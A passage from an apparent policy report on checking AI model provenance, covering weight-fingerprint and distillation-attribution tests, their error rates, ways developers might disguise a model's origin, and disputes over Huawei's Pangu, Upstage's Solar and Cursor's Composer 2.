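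An origin rule can let developers keep most of those secrets. It requires the names of teacher models, and the EU already makes providers publish the names of models on the market that generated their training data. Developers can list amounts, prompts and training methods in a confidential file. Some will want to hide an unrestricted teacher because its owner's terms forbid distillation. The regulator could accept that name in confidence too, since it doesn't affect whether the model descends from A.

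Inspectors could work at the developer's premises. They would hash the training files, compare the hashes with the signed declaration, search the files for any of A's answers that the inspectors already had, and leave with their findings but no data. The EU has some of the necessary powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But when the AI Office supervises the training summaries, it does not check whether a provider used specific content, which an inspector looking for A's answers would have to do.

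The accused developer also needs to see the evidence against it, which may include another company's secrets. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft EU procedure that gives companies access to the case file only through outside advisers. Under a similar arrangement, C's outside lawyers and technical experts could challenge a dataset supplier's records without showing them to C's engineers.

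An inspector has no authority in a state outside the agreement, but member states can make inspection a condition of sale in their markets. That condition gives them little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing there. The duty to declare would then fall on companies that build on the model, as Harvey did when it built Tenet on Kimi K3. Harvey can declare that it used K3, but it can't confirm which teacher models K3's developer used.

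## Testing weights for fine-tuned copies

The base model is the easiest entry in a declaration to check. If B's developer falsely claims to have trained B from scratch, an inspector who has the weights of both A and B can usually show that B started from A. The inspector can do this without training records or the developer's cooperation, though it sometimes takes a few dozen prompts. The same tests can't show that C learned from A, because C contains none of A's weights.

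### Why a copy stays close to its original

Ordinary fine-tuning is too short to move a model's weights far, so a fine-tuned copy's weights still resemble the original's. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why the resemblance also outlasts much longer training. Rotating all of a model's internal coordinates together, and adjusting the surrounding weights to match, leaves its outputs unchanged. These rotations don't affect how well the model predicts text, so the gradient, which sets the direction in which training moves the weights, is zero along them. Training therefore leaves the coordinates arranged roughly as the random starting values set them. Two models with different starting values end up with unrelated arrangements, even if their developers train them on the same data.

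The argument is exact only for some training algorithms. It holds approximately for AdamW, a very common one. Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches after trillions of tokens of further training.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on a similar idea. A layer computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and random starting values favour no particular order of these units. If two models are independent, shuffling the units of one should make it neither more nor less similar to the other. The examiner makes T shuffled versions of one model, measures how similar each is to the other model, and calculates

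p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar as the real one) / (T + 1)

If the real model is more similar than each of 99 shuffled versions, p is 0.01. An examiner who flags a model only when p is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of independent models. Zhu and colleagues also give a faster version of the test that reaches much smaller p-values without as many shuffles.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. The models included Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

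This version fails if someone reorders the copy's hidden units after training. A second version matches up the two models' units before comparing them, so it still works after reordering and across different architectures. It can also locate reused parts, such as the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used in Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values are not exact, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be.

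### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models block by block. Each block of a language model reads a running representation of the text, computes a correction and adds it back. The method has four steps:

1. For each block, multiply the matrix that writes the correction by the matrix that reads the representation: M = W_out × W_in.
2. Subtract what trained models have in common: R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I, where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix.
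3. Write R out as one long list of numbers and scale the list to length 1. This is the block's signature, φ.
4. Pair each block of A with the most similar block of the suspect model, and average the products of their signatures over all L blocks: score = (1/L) × Σ φ_A · φ_B.

A model scores 1 against itself, and unrelated models score about 0. Step 2 matters because training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in every model of this type, which makes unrelated models look slightly alike. In a test on small language models, the subtraction cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

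Step 1 protects the score against reordering of the hidden units. Reordering changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in the product. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the units in fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, a plain comparison of weights lost over 93% of its signal, while their score did not change.

They also compared Llama 2-7B with ten public models of the same shape. Meta's chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored only 0.336, but that was still far above the seven independently trained models, none of which scored above 0.0004.

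### Spectral fingerprints

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use far less information. For each weight matrix W they calculate a single number,

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

The sum also equals the sum of W's squared singular values, hence the name "spectral". Singular values measure how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. A model with 32 layers has 32 such sums for each type of matrix. The score, which Chen and colleagues call Trace, is the correlation between two models' sequences of sums, averaged over seven types of matrix.

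All 20 pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series scored between 0.45 and 0.93, and 27 pairs of unrelated models scored between 0.03 and 0.62. A cut-off between 0.93 and 0.997 would separate the shared-base pairs from the rest, but the shared-base pairs differed only by ordinary post-training. A model with as much further training as CodeLlama might score between those two values.

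A second measure compares the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as Chen and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 5,200 to 52,000 examples. Quantising a model to 4 bits, which involves no training, lowered it much further, to 0.357, so a developer could not use a low score to argue that its model was largely new.

### Attention-based fingerprints

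*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs both models and compares their attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The examiner needs access to these internal numbers, not just the models' answers.

The test uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, for example a statement that parallel lines "never" intersect and one that they "always" do. For each attention head (one of the model's many separate attention calculations), the examiner subtracts one prompt's attention matrix from the other's, ΔA = A₂ − A₁, and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. The values for all the heads form one row of a table F, with a row for each pair of prompts. The product K = F × Fᵀ then records how similar the model's reaction to each pair is to its reaction to every other pair. After centring K for both models, the examiner calculates

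score = tr(K_A × K_B) / √(tr(K_A × K_A) × tr(K_B × K_B))

K is a 60 × 60 table no matter how many layers a model has, so the test can compare models of different shapes. The test takes about five minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Changes the tests survive

The table gives each test's scores after different changes to a copy. Each test has its own scale, so the last row gives scores for unrelated models. A dash means the study's main results do not cover that change.

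| Change to the copy | Centred residual signature | Trace | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.98 or more | 0.997 or more | 0.998 or more |
| Hundreds of billions of tokens of further training | 0.336 (CodeLlama) | – | 0.98 or more |
| Quantisation | 0.999 | 1.000 | – |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 0.855 or more, with up to 70% removed | 1.000, with up to 30% removed | 0.987 or more, even with whole parts removed |
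| Merging | Falls with the original's share | 1.000 for two relatives | 0.95 or more |
| Reordering hidden units | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| None (unrelated models) | 0.004 or less | 0.03 to 0.62 | 8 of 33 above 0.25, none above 0.9 |

For Trace and AttnDiff, the entries on reordering follow from the formulas, since reordering changes neither a sum of squares nor a model's attention.

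The centred signature requires two models of the same depth and width, so it can't test a copy with missing layers. In experiments on merged models, all very small networks, the score closely tracked the share of weights that came from the original, but Thakur and Khoury counted a merged model as related only if that share was at least half. A copy diluted to 0.1% by the repeated merges discussed earlier would almost certainly look unrelated, so a weights rule without a lower limit would cover models that inspectors can't recognise.

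A developer can also train a copy to fool a test. Thakur and Khoury did this with a very small network and lowered its score to the level of an unrelated model, but its prediction error rose by 1.5%. In a trial on one pair of models, Zhang and colleagues trained the copy to fool the AttnDiff test on some of the examiner's prompts. The score on those prompts fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but on new prompts it stayed at 0.988 or above. An inspectorate should therefore keep its prompts secret and replace them after use.

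### Error rates

A test can separate every related model in a study from every unrelated one and still have an unknown error rate. Thakur and Khoury set their cut-off at the highest score among independently trained models. With n such models, the smallest p-value they can report is 1/(n + 1). For the seven models shaped like Llama 2, that is 1/8, or 12.5%, however high a suspect scores. To report 1%, an examiner would need 99 independently trained models with A's architecture, and few architectures, if any, have that many.

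Choosing a cut-off for AttnDiff means trading false positives against missed relatives. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 36 relatives of Llama 2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.25, it caught every relative but also flagged 8 unrelated models. At 0.9, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 relatives.

Results also depend on the models in the study. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on a public benchmark, setting each method's cut-off to flag 1% of unrelated pairs. Their own method caught all the related pairs, but REEF, which compares internal activations, caught only 63%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, REEF separated related from unrelated models almost as well as AttnDiff. A regulator should measure a test's error rate on models similar to the one in dispute.

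Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for a general search. Suppose a regulator tests 2,000 public models, 10 of which descend from A. It may find all 10, but it will also flag about 20 unrelated ones. A flag from such a test justifies a second test or a request for training records, but not a sales ban.

A match also doesn't show which model descends from the other, or whether either does. Suppose A's maker started from an open, unrestricted base model, and another company fine-tuned the same base on permitted chips. The other company's model will match A, although neither descends from the other. To avoid punishing that company, the examiner has to compare both models with the base and check release dates or intermediate checkpoints.

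### Distilled students and models behind an API

Tests that compare weights do not detect distillation into an unrelated base model. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights. Thakur and Khoury trained students from scratch on their teachers' output probabilities, and the students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. If C's developer submits C for such a test against A, the result will be negative, and a regulator must not treat that as clearance.

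The tests can still check part of C's declaration. Chen and colleagues compared one of R1's students with its Qwen base and got a score of 0.999, which confirms the base but gives no information about the teacher.

AttnDiff may be a partial exception because it compares how models process text. Zhang and colleagues used it to test FuseLLM-7B, whose developers combined three models through their output probabilities instead of their weights. FuseLLM-7B scored about 0.79 against the two of those models from other families, higher than at least 25 of the 33 unrelated models but below the 0.9 cut-off. The next section covers tests designed to find a teacher.

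If B's developer sells access only through an API, outsiders can't run any of these tests, and methods that use only a model's answers are weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one such method identified 30 of the 36 relatives but also flagged 12 of the 33 unrelated models. Another, which uses specially constructed prompts, flagged only one unrelated model but identified just 20 relatives. These methods are weaker partly because models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, as Zhang and Goldstein note. Rare knowledge is better evidence of a model's origin, and they cite a case in which questions about oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient Chinese script, helped link Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM.

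A regulator could run the weight tests during an inspection at the developer's premises. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) proposes a method that needs no visit. Its fingerprint measures how a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and it matched all 76 derivatives in the study to the right one of six families. The fingerprint was much weaker for a pruned model. The developer would publish a short code computed from the fingerprint, with a cryptographic proof that the code came from the developer's weights. The scheme is still theoretical, and the regulator would also need evidence that the API runs those weights.

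### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of TMTPost. Huawei's AI laboratory denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the laboratory's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The laboratory also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. That claim would matter under an origin rule, because if Pangu did start from Qwen, it would also depend on whichever chips Alibaba used.

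*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to Trace. It takes the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices. Across all layers, this gives four sequences per model, which are then correlated with another model's. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means turning a smaller model into a larger one and training it further. They gave no false positive rate.

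Later results make 0.927 look less unusual. Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to their 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. The highest, 0.956, was for Llama 2-7B and a DeepSeek model. A likely reason is that the sequences are short and often change gradually with depth, so two can follow similar curves without a common origin.

In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, the measure caught 99% of related pairs while flagging 1% of unrelated ones. But all 20 shared-base pairs in Chen and colleagues' study scored at least 0.997, well above Pangu's 0.927. Upcycling and further training on the 13 trillion tokens reported in Huawei's documentation could have lowered a true copy's score that far, but two unrelated models could also score 0.927. The correlation therefore justified an investigation but did not prove copying.

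The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, zhangxinyue reports. Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without copying any weights. Checkpoints from the start of Pangu's training would be much stronger evidence either way, since a model trained from scratch begins with random weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained, The Decoder reported.

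### South Korea's contest for models built from scratch

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build domestic models with public support, according to AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. SemiAnalysis reports that the ministry planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained, and that the programme's budget was about $350 million. Teams had to develop their models from scratch, so a team could lose its place if its model was found to derive from a foreign one.

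On 1 January 2026, weeks before the first elimination, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that his main evidence was a 96.8% cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scale factors that a model applies to its internal values.

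Two models can have such a high similarity without any copying. Developers usually start LayerNorm parameters at 1, and most stay positive. Suppose the parameters of two unrelated models vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 18% of that average. Their cosine similarity will be about 1/(1 + 0.18²), or 97%. Most of that comes from the shared average, which is not evidence of ancestry. Subtracting the average first lowers the expected similarity to about zero. Thakur and Khoury's second step removes a shared component for the same reason. Comparing Solar with a few models that were certainly unrelated to it would also have shown whether 96.8% was unusual.

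Upstage responded on 2 January with a public verification session in Seoul, where it disclosed the model's entire training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Digital Today reports that the company also had to explain borrowed code, and said it had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face to make Solar easier to run, as the codebase's licence allowed, and had since corrected the licence wording. Yoo (2026) writes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and a technical verification.

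Upstage could answer quickly because it had kept its records and was willing to show them. A smaller company might have lost its place, or its customers, before it could gather its records. An agency that receives an accusation like Ko's should compare the score with scores for unrelated models before it publishes a name.

Naver Cloud and NC AI were out of the contest by the end of January, according to AI Scroll. A contest that requires models to be built from scratch also needs a rule on whether one borrowed component, such as a few shared layers, disqualifies a model. Zhu and colleagues' second test could help judges apply that rule. It showed, for example, that StripedHyena-7B shares some layers with Mistral-7B.

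### Cursor's undisclosed base model

By contrast, the claim that Cursor's Composer 2 descended from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was true. The first clue, an identifier in Cursor's API responses, was weak evidence, since such a label could be a leftover or a mistake. Cursor settled the matter by confirming the claim, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partnership facilitated by the hosting company Fireworks AI, and that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later described in a paper how it had trained Composer 2 from Kimi's open weights, and that it used the same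 recipe for Composer 2.5.

Cursor had little to lose by confirming that it used K2.5, because the use was authorised. If an agreement had restricted K2.5, a regulator could not have relied on Cursor to confirm the use and would have needed access to the weights.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, K2.5. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as K2.5's. The EU presumes a significant change above one-third, so this would be nine times the threshold. Composer 2 would still count as a descendant of K2.5 under a weights rule, but there is little evidence that a test would recognise such a model. Llemma's extra training was only 37.5% of Llama 2's, and CodeLlama's centred score had already fallen to 0.336. Before relying on these tests against a developer with that much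 computing power, a regulator should try them on models that have a known base and were further trained with several times the base's compute.

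## Testing behaviour for signs of distillation

C contains none of A's weights, but it was trained on A's answers and probably reproduces some of A's patterns of wording and reasoning. An inspector can test C for those patterns even if A's maker never added a watermark and won't share its account records. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of distillation, because well-trained models answer many questions in similar ways. Each test therefore needs a baseline for how much resemblance to expect without distillation.

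### Scoring candidate teachers against a reference model

Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspect as the baseline. The examiner needs the suspect S, a reference model R (ideally the base from which its developer made S) and a list of candidate teachers. The test has four steps:

1. Send every candidate the same questions, about 200 of them, and keep the answers. They don't have to be the questions used in the distillation.
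2. For each answer, calculate the suspect's loss ℓ_S, the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability S gives to each token.
3. Calculate the reference model's loss ℓ_R on the same answer.
4. Subtract to get the score, ℓ_R − ℓ_S, and average the scores for each candidate. The candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose the reference model's average loss is 1.20 on A's answers and 0.80 on those of an unrestricted model, G. The suspect's losses are 0.90 and 0.70. Both models have a lower loss on G's answers, but the suspect improves on the reference model by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.10 on G's, which suggests that it was distilled from A.

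To check the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models from four small base models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that improved on their base models. The candidates were the three teachers and a fourth model that had taught none of the students. The test picked the right teacher for all 19. Ranking candidates by the suspect's loss alone, without the reference model, picked the right teacher for only two.

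The test still worked when the students had trained on mathematics and the examiner asked about programming. In a trial with one small base model, it also identified each of the three teachers after the student had trained on just 32 answers. A match is therefore weak evidence of how much a student learned, or of whether its developer used more than some minimum number of answers.

The choice of reference model matters more. Some students of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were built on an instruction-trained Llama model. For these students, the test succeeded with an older instruction-trained Llama as the reference but failed with Llama versions that had no instruction training. Unusual prompts can also cause errors. When the teacher had answered in a special format unknown to the examiner, the test identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidates a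 few of the student's answers as examples raised that to three.

### Deciding whether distillation took place

A ranking always has a winner, even if the true teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore also measure the margin between the two highest averages,

δ = s₁ − s₂

In the example above, δ is 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.20. The examiner reports distillation only if δ is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions, and both sets point to the same teacher. The examiner sets the threshold beforehand, using students whose teachers are known.

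This test is much less reliable than the ranking. It detected 13 of the 19 students: all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning, but only one of the seven taught by Llama-3.3-70B, which did not. Rawat and colleagues then removed each student's true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did for 5 of the 19 when they had used only students of other teachers.

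An inspector investigating A for the first time would be in that weaker position, with no known students of A to use in setting the threshold. Borrowing a threshold from elsewhere is risky. One that was correct in 65 of 76 controlled trials was correct in only 15 of 28 trials on real models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, barely better than chance. After Rawat and colleagues reset it using other R1 students, it was correct in 26 of 28. An inspector who could query A could train a few students on its answers and use them to set the threshold.

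### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the ranking to three well-known models whose teachers, if they had any, are not public.

The result for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is the easiest to interpret because Alibaba had released a preview version that could serve as the reference. R1 ranked highest on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates fit too, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the finished QwQ-32B in March. These findings are a good reason to ask Alibaba what it trained on between the two versions, but they don't show that it queried R1. It could have used a public dataset of R1's answers or a teacher missing from the list that writes like R1.

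For R1, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. A second check used o1's tendency to write unusual characters. The examiner takes two versions of each o1 answer, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place, and measures how much the codes raise the suspect model's loss relative to the reference model's. R1's gap was 0.937, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students deliberately trained on o1 and at most 0.037 for models not expected to have learned from o1.

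R1's gap is about thirteen times as large as those of known o1 students, so although it looks damning, it needs an explanation other than more distillation. Part of the explanation may be how much R1 differs from its reference model. Changing the reference more than doubled the gap for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.32 with a smaller model from the same release to 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. Rawat and colleagues treat the check as a cue, not as standalone evidence. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one of the study's authors and helped fund the work.

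GPT-OSS had no suitable reference model. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. OpenAI might have trained GPT-OSS on their outputs, or all three models might share traits that originated with o1, which would be unremarkable for GPT-OSS because OpenAI made both. The ranking can't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning and o1 therefore scores too low as a candidate. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion highly uncertain.

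### Testing text alone

The reference-based test requires the probabilities that the suspect model gives to someone else's text, and most companies don't provide these through an API. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, by Minwoo Jang and colleagues, introduces SCOUT, a test that needs only written answers. It builds on *Who Taught You That?* (2025), which found that student models keep some of their teacher's sentence patterns and that these patterns identify the teacher better than word counts do.

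SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, organises its answers under numbered step headings, Qwen-3-8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects and articles. The average counts over all questions form a candidate's profile. SCOUT drops the 15% of patterns that vary least among the candidates, then measures the distance d between each of the suspect's answers and each profile. The score for a candidate T is

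Z(T) = average over all questions of (d − μ) / σ

where μ is the average distance of the other candidates from T on that question, and σ is the spread of those distances over all questions. A low score means that the suspect is closer to T than the other candidates usually are. The examiner picks the candidate with the lowest score, or none if the runner-up is too close.

As described earlier, Jang and colleagues used SCOUT to link all twelve descendants of R1's students to R1. The method worked with two sets of conversation prompts and two sets of mathematics questions, and it correctly found no link for the two base models that predated the distillation. With five mathematics questions, it linked an average of 10.7 of the twelve descendants to R1, and with 100 it linked all of them.

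The reference-based test recognised only 3 of the 12 when its baseline was already distilled from R1. With the original bases, it identified all 12 on mathematics, but none on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other. Other methods also did poorly on conversation. Two language models asked to pick the most likely teacher recognised at least 11 of the 12 on mathematics and at most one on conversation.

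In controlled trials, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified no other model as the teacher.

However, the result depends on which other models are candidates. Jang and colleagues tested seven of R1's direct students with ten candidates, and SCOUT picked R1 every time. When they added the other six students as candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. The reference-based test still picked R1 for six of the seven. An examiner without a clean reference should therefore read a match with A as a match with A or one of its close relatives.

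*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) applies authorship attribution, the identification of a writer from style, to the same problem. It attributed two students of a GPT model to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Four deployed models with no reported teacher resembled a single family about as strongly as the known students did. This resemblance makes them worth investigating, but it could also come from shared public data.

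Coding agents can also be compared by the sequence of actions they take. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student used all of its teacher's types of action, but shared only about a fifth of its more detailed patterns of tool use. Without the same figures for unrelated agents, it is hard to say whether a fifth is a lot.

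### Shadow models

An examiner can also build the baseline by training shadow models, some distilled from the suspected teacher and others not. The examiner then checks which group the suspect model resembles.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained 50 distilled shadows and 50 independent ones from a small Llama model. The distilled shadows learned from the reasoning of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 questions, and the independent ones learned from reference answers to the same questions. For each question, they measured how well a suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and calculated how many times more likely that result would be for a distilled shadow than for an independent one. They summed the logarithms of these ratios to score the suspect. They then calculated the score's p-value with the formula from the previous section's shuffling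 test for weights, using independent shadows in place of shuffled versions.

A single question hardly separated the distilled suspects from the independent ones, but the test, using the totals, flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.

Of these tests, only this one is designed to bound the false positive rate for a particular teacher and suspect, which a regulator would want to present in a hearing. But with 50 shadow models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 independent shadow models, and training that many from a large base model would be very expensive.

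The test also assumes that the examiner knows some of the questions used in the distillation and that the suspect was trained in the same way as the shadow models. Chen and Du expect the questions to come from the teacher's account logs, which A's maker can refuse to provide. An inspector might instead find the questions in the files of the suspect's developer, but those files may already show whether distillation took place.

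*Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of shadow, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The examiner trains one shadow to imitate the teacher and another to imitate the suspect, using text alone, then compares which sub-networks handle which subjects and which ones work together. Similar routing in the two shadows suggests that the suspect was distilled from the teacher.

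In a test on nine pairs of small models, each with one student of R1 and one model trained without it, the method picked the student every time. A version that read the student's routing directly scored 94% averaged over four subject areas, or eight of the nine pairs. Asking the models about their identity failed every time. But the test was easier than an inspector's task, because the examiner knew that one model in each pair was a student. The experiment doesn't show how often the method would wrongly identify a model examined alone as a student.

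### Traces of the training questions

A student may also reveal which questions it trained on. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, found that a distilled model is unusually certain of its own words when it answers a question from its training set. Their score for a question is

(1/E) × Σ (1 − p)^0.6

over the first 300 tokens of the model's answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote and E is the number of tokens with p below 1. Low scores suggest that the model has seen the question before.

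The score worked best on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the s1 dataset, where it identified 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of new ones. Given one question of each kind, it would rank them correctly 92% of the time. In the worst of nine combinations of model and dataset, that figure was 56%, little better than guessing.

An inspector doesn't need to be right about each question. At the best-case rates, 100 questions from a suspected dataset would produce about 47 flags if the developer had used them and about one if it hadn't. This could help check whether D's developer used a public dataset without declaring it. The test requires access only to the student, not to A.

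However, it identifies only the questions, not the model that answered them. For example, the s1 and s1.1 datasets contain the same questions, with answers from Gemini in s1 and from R1 in s1.1. If a dataset circulates in two such versions, the inspector needs other evidence to show which one a developer used.

### Several teachers, rewritten answers and students of students

Rawat and colleagues validated their test mainly on students that had one teacher and no training after distillation. A developer who wants to hide A can easily avoid these conditions, perhaps most effectively by adding a second teacher.

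Jang and colleagues tested this with 18 students that had each learned from one teacher. They trained each student further on 800 answers from each of two other teachers separately, making 36 cases. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 cases after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 new answers, they removed the second teacher from the list of candidates to see whether the first would reappear. The first teacher ranked top in all 18 cases early in the second round of training, but in only 6 by the end, as often as expected by chance. The reference-based test also switched to the new teacher in 14 of 18 cases.

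C's developer could therefore train on A's answers and finish with a few hundred from G. This needn't reduce C's ability. When the second teacher was the stronger one, the students' median accuracy rose by 14 points on two mathematics tests, and when it was weaker, their accuracy fell by 11 and 14 points. The experiment doesn't show how much the students kept from the first teacher, so C might lose some of what its developer wanted from A.

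Teachers are easier to detect when a model learns from them together than when it learns from them one after the other. Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its sentence patterns shifted towards those of both teachers, and the shift was still visible in four later versions. But Jang and colleagues already knew which teachers to look for, and SCOUT usually identifies only one.

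The developer could also have G paraphrase A's answers before training on them. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would then point to the original author, the rewriter or neither. Chen and Du tested paraphrasing on a small scale. It moved suspects into the gap between the two groups of shadows, more so when a different model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged them all. Training new shadows on paraphrased text restored a clear separation. An examiner who guesses the method of disguise can apparently correct for it, at least when one small model teaches another.

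E raises a further problem because it never saw A's answers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a harmless trait down ten generations of students. By the tenth, the students no longer showed the trait when asked without the training system prompt, but a probe of their internal activations still found it. At the estimated rate of decay, the probe would keep about half its strength after thirty generations. An inspector who checked only answers could therefore miss an inherited trait that was still present in the weights. But every generation started from the same base model, so the result may not apply to E, whose developer could have used any base model.

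Any test that uses only a model's answers also has an upper limit on its accuracy. Jang and colleagues show that when two training histories are equally likely, such a test can be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of answers they produce. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If C would give the same answers with or without A in its past, TV is 0 and even the best possible test is right only half the time.

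### How many flags would be false

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 50 of which are students of A. A test that catches 95% of students will flag 47.5 of them on average. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 models, that adds 9.5 false flags, so one flag in six is false. If it wrongly flags 5%, there are 47.5 false flags, and half of all flags are false.

The published studies are too small to show which of these rates is closer to the truth. SCOUT falsely flagged none of the 38 students in the main controlled trials, but a test with a 7.6% false positive rate would do the same in 38 independent trials about one time in 20. Those 38 were also students of other models, with the real teacher removed from the list, so they don't show how often the test would flag a model that had no teacher.

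A test for derived models can be much less reliable in a search than in a study. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that detects fine-tuned copies from outputs alone. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived from the suspected parent. That share depends on what proportion of the tested models were derived. If half the models in a study are derived and 95% of the test's flags are correct, only half its flags would be correct in a search where one model in 20 is derived.

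A longer list of restricted models makes this worse. If a test wrongly matches an innocent model to any given teacher 1% of the time, and the regulator checks against 20 restricted teachers, it will flag about 18% of innocent models, assuming the errors are independent. In the example, that is about 170 developers. The regulator would have to require stronger evidence for each match as the list grows.

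The same test is much more useful for following up a lead. Suppose an invoice or a former employee's account puts the probability that C learned from A at 50%. A match from the test with a 5% false positive rate then raises it to 95%. A match from a second test raises it further, but treating the two tests as independent overstates the increase if both respond to the same habits of style.

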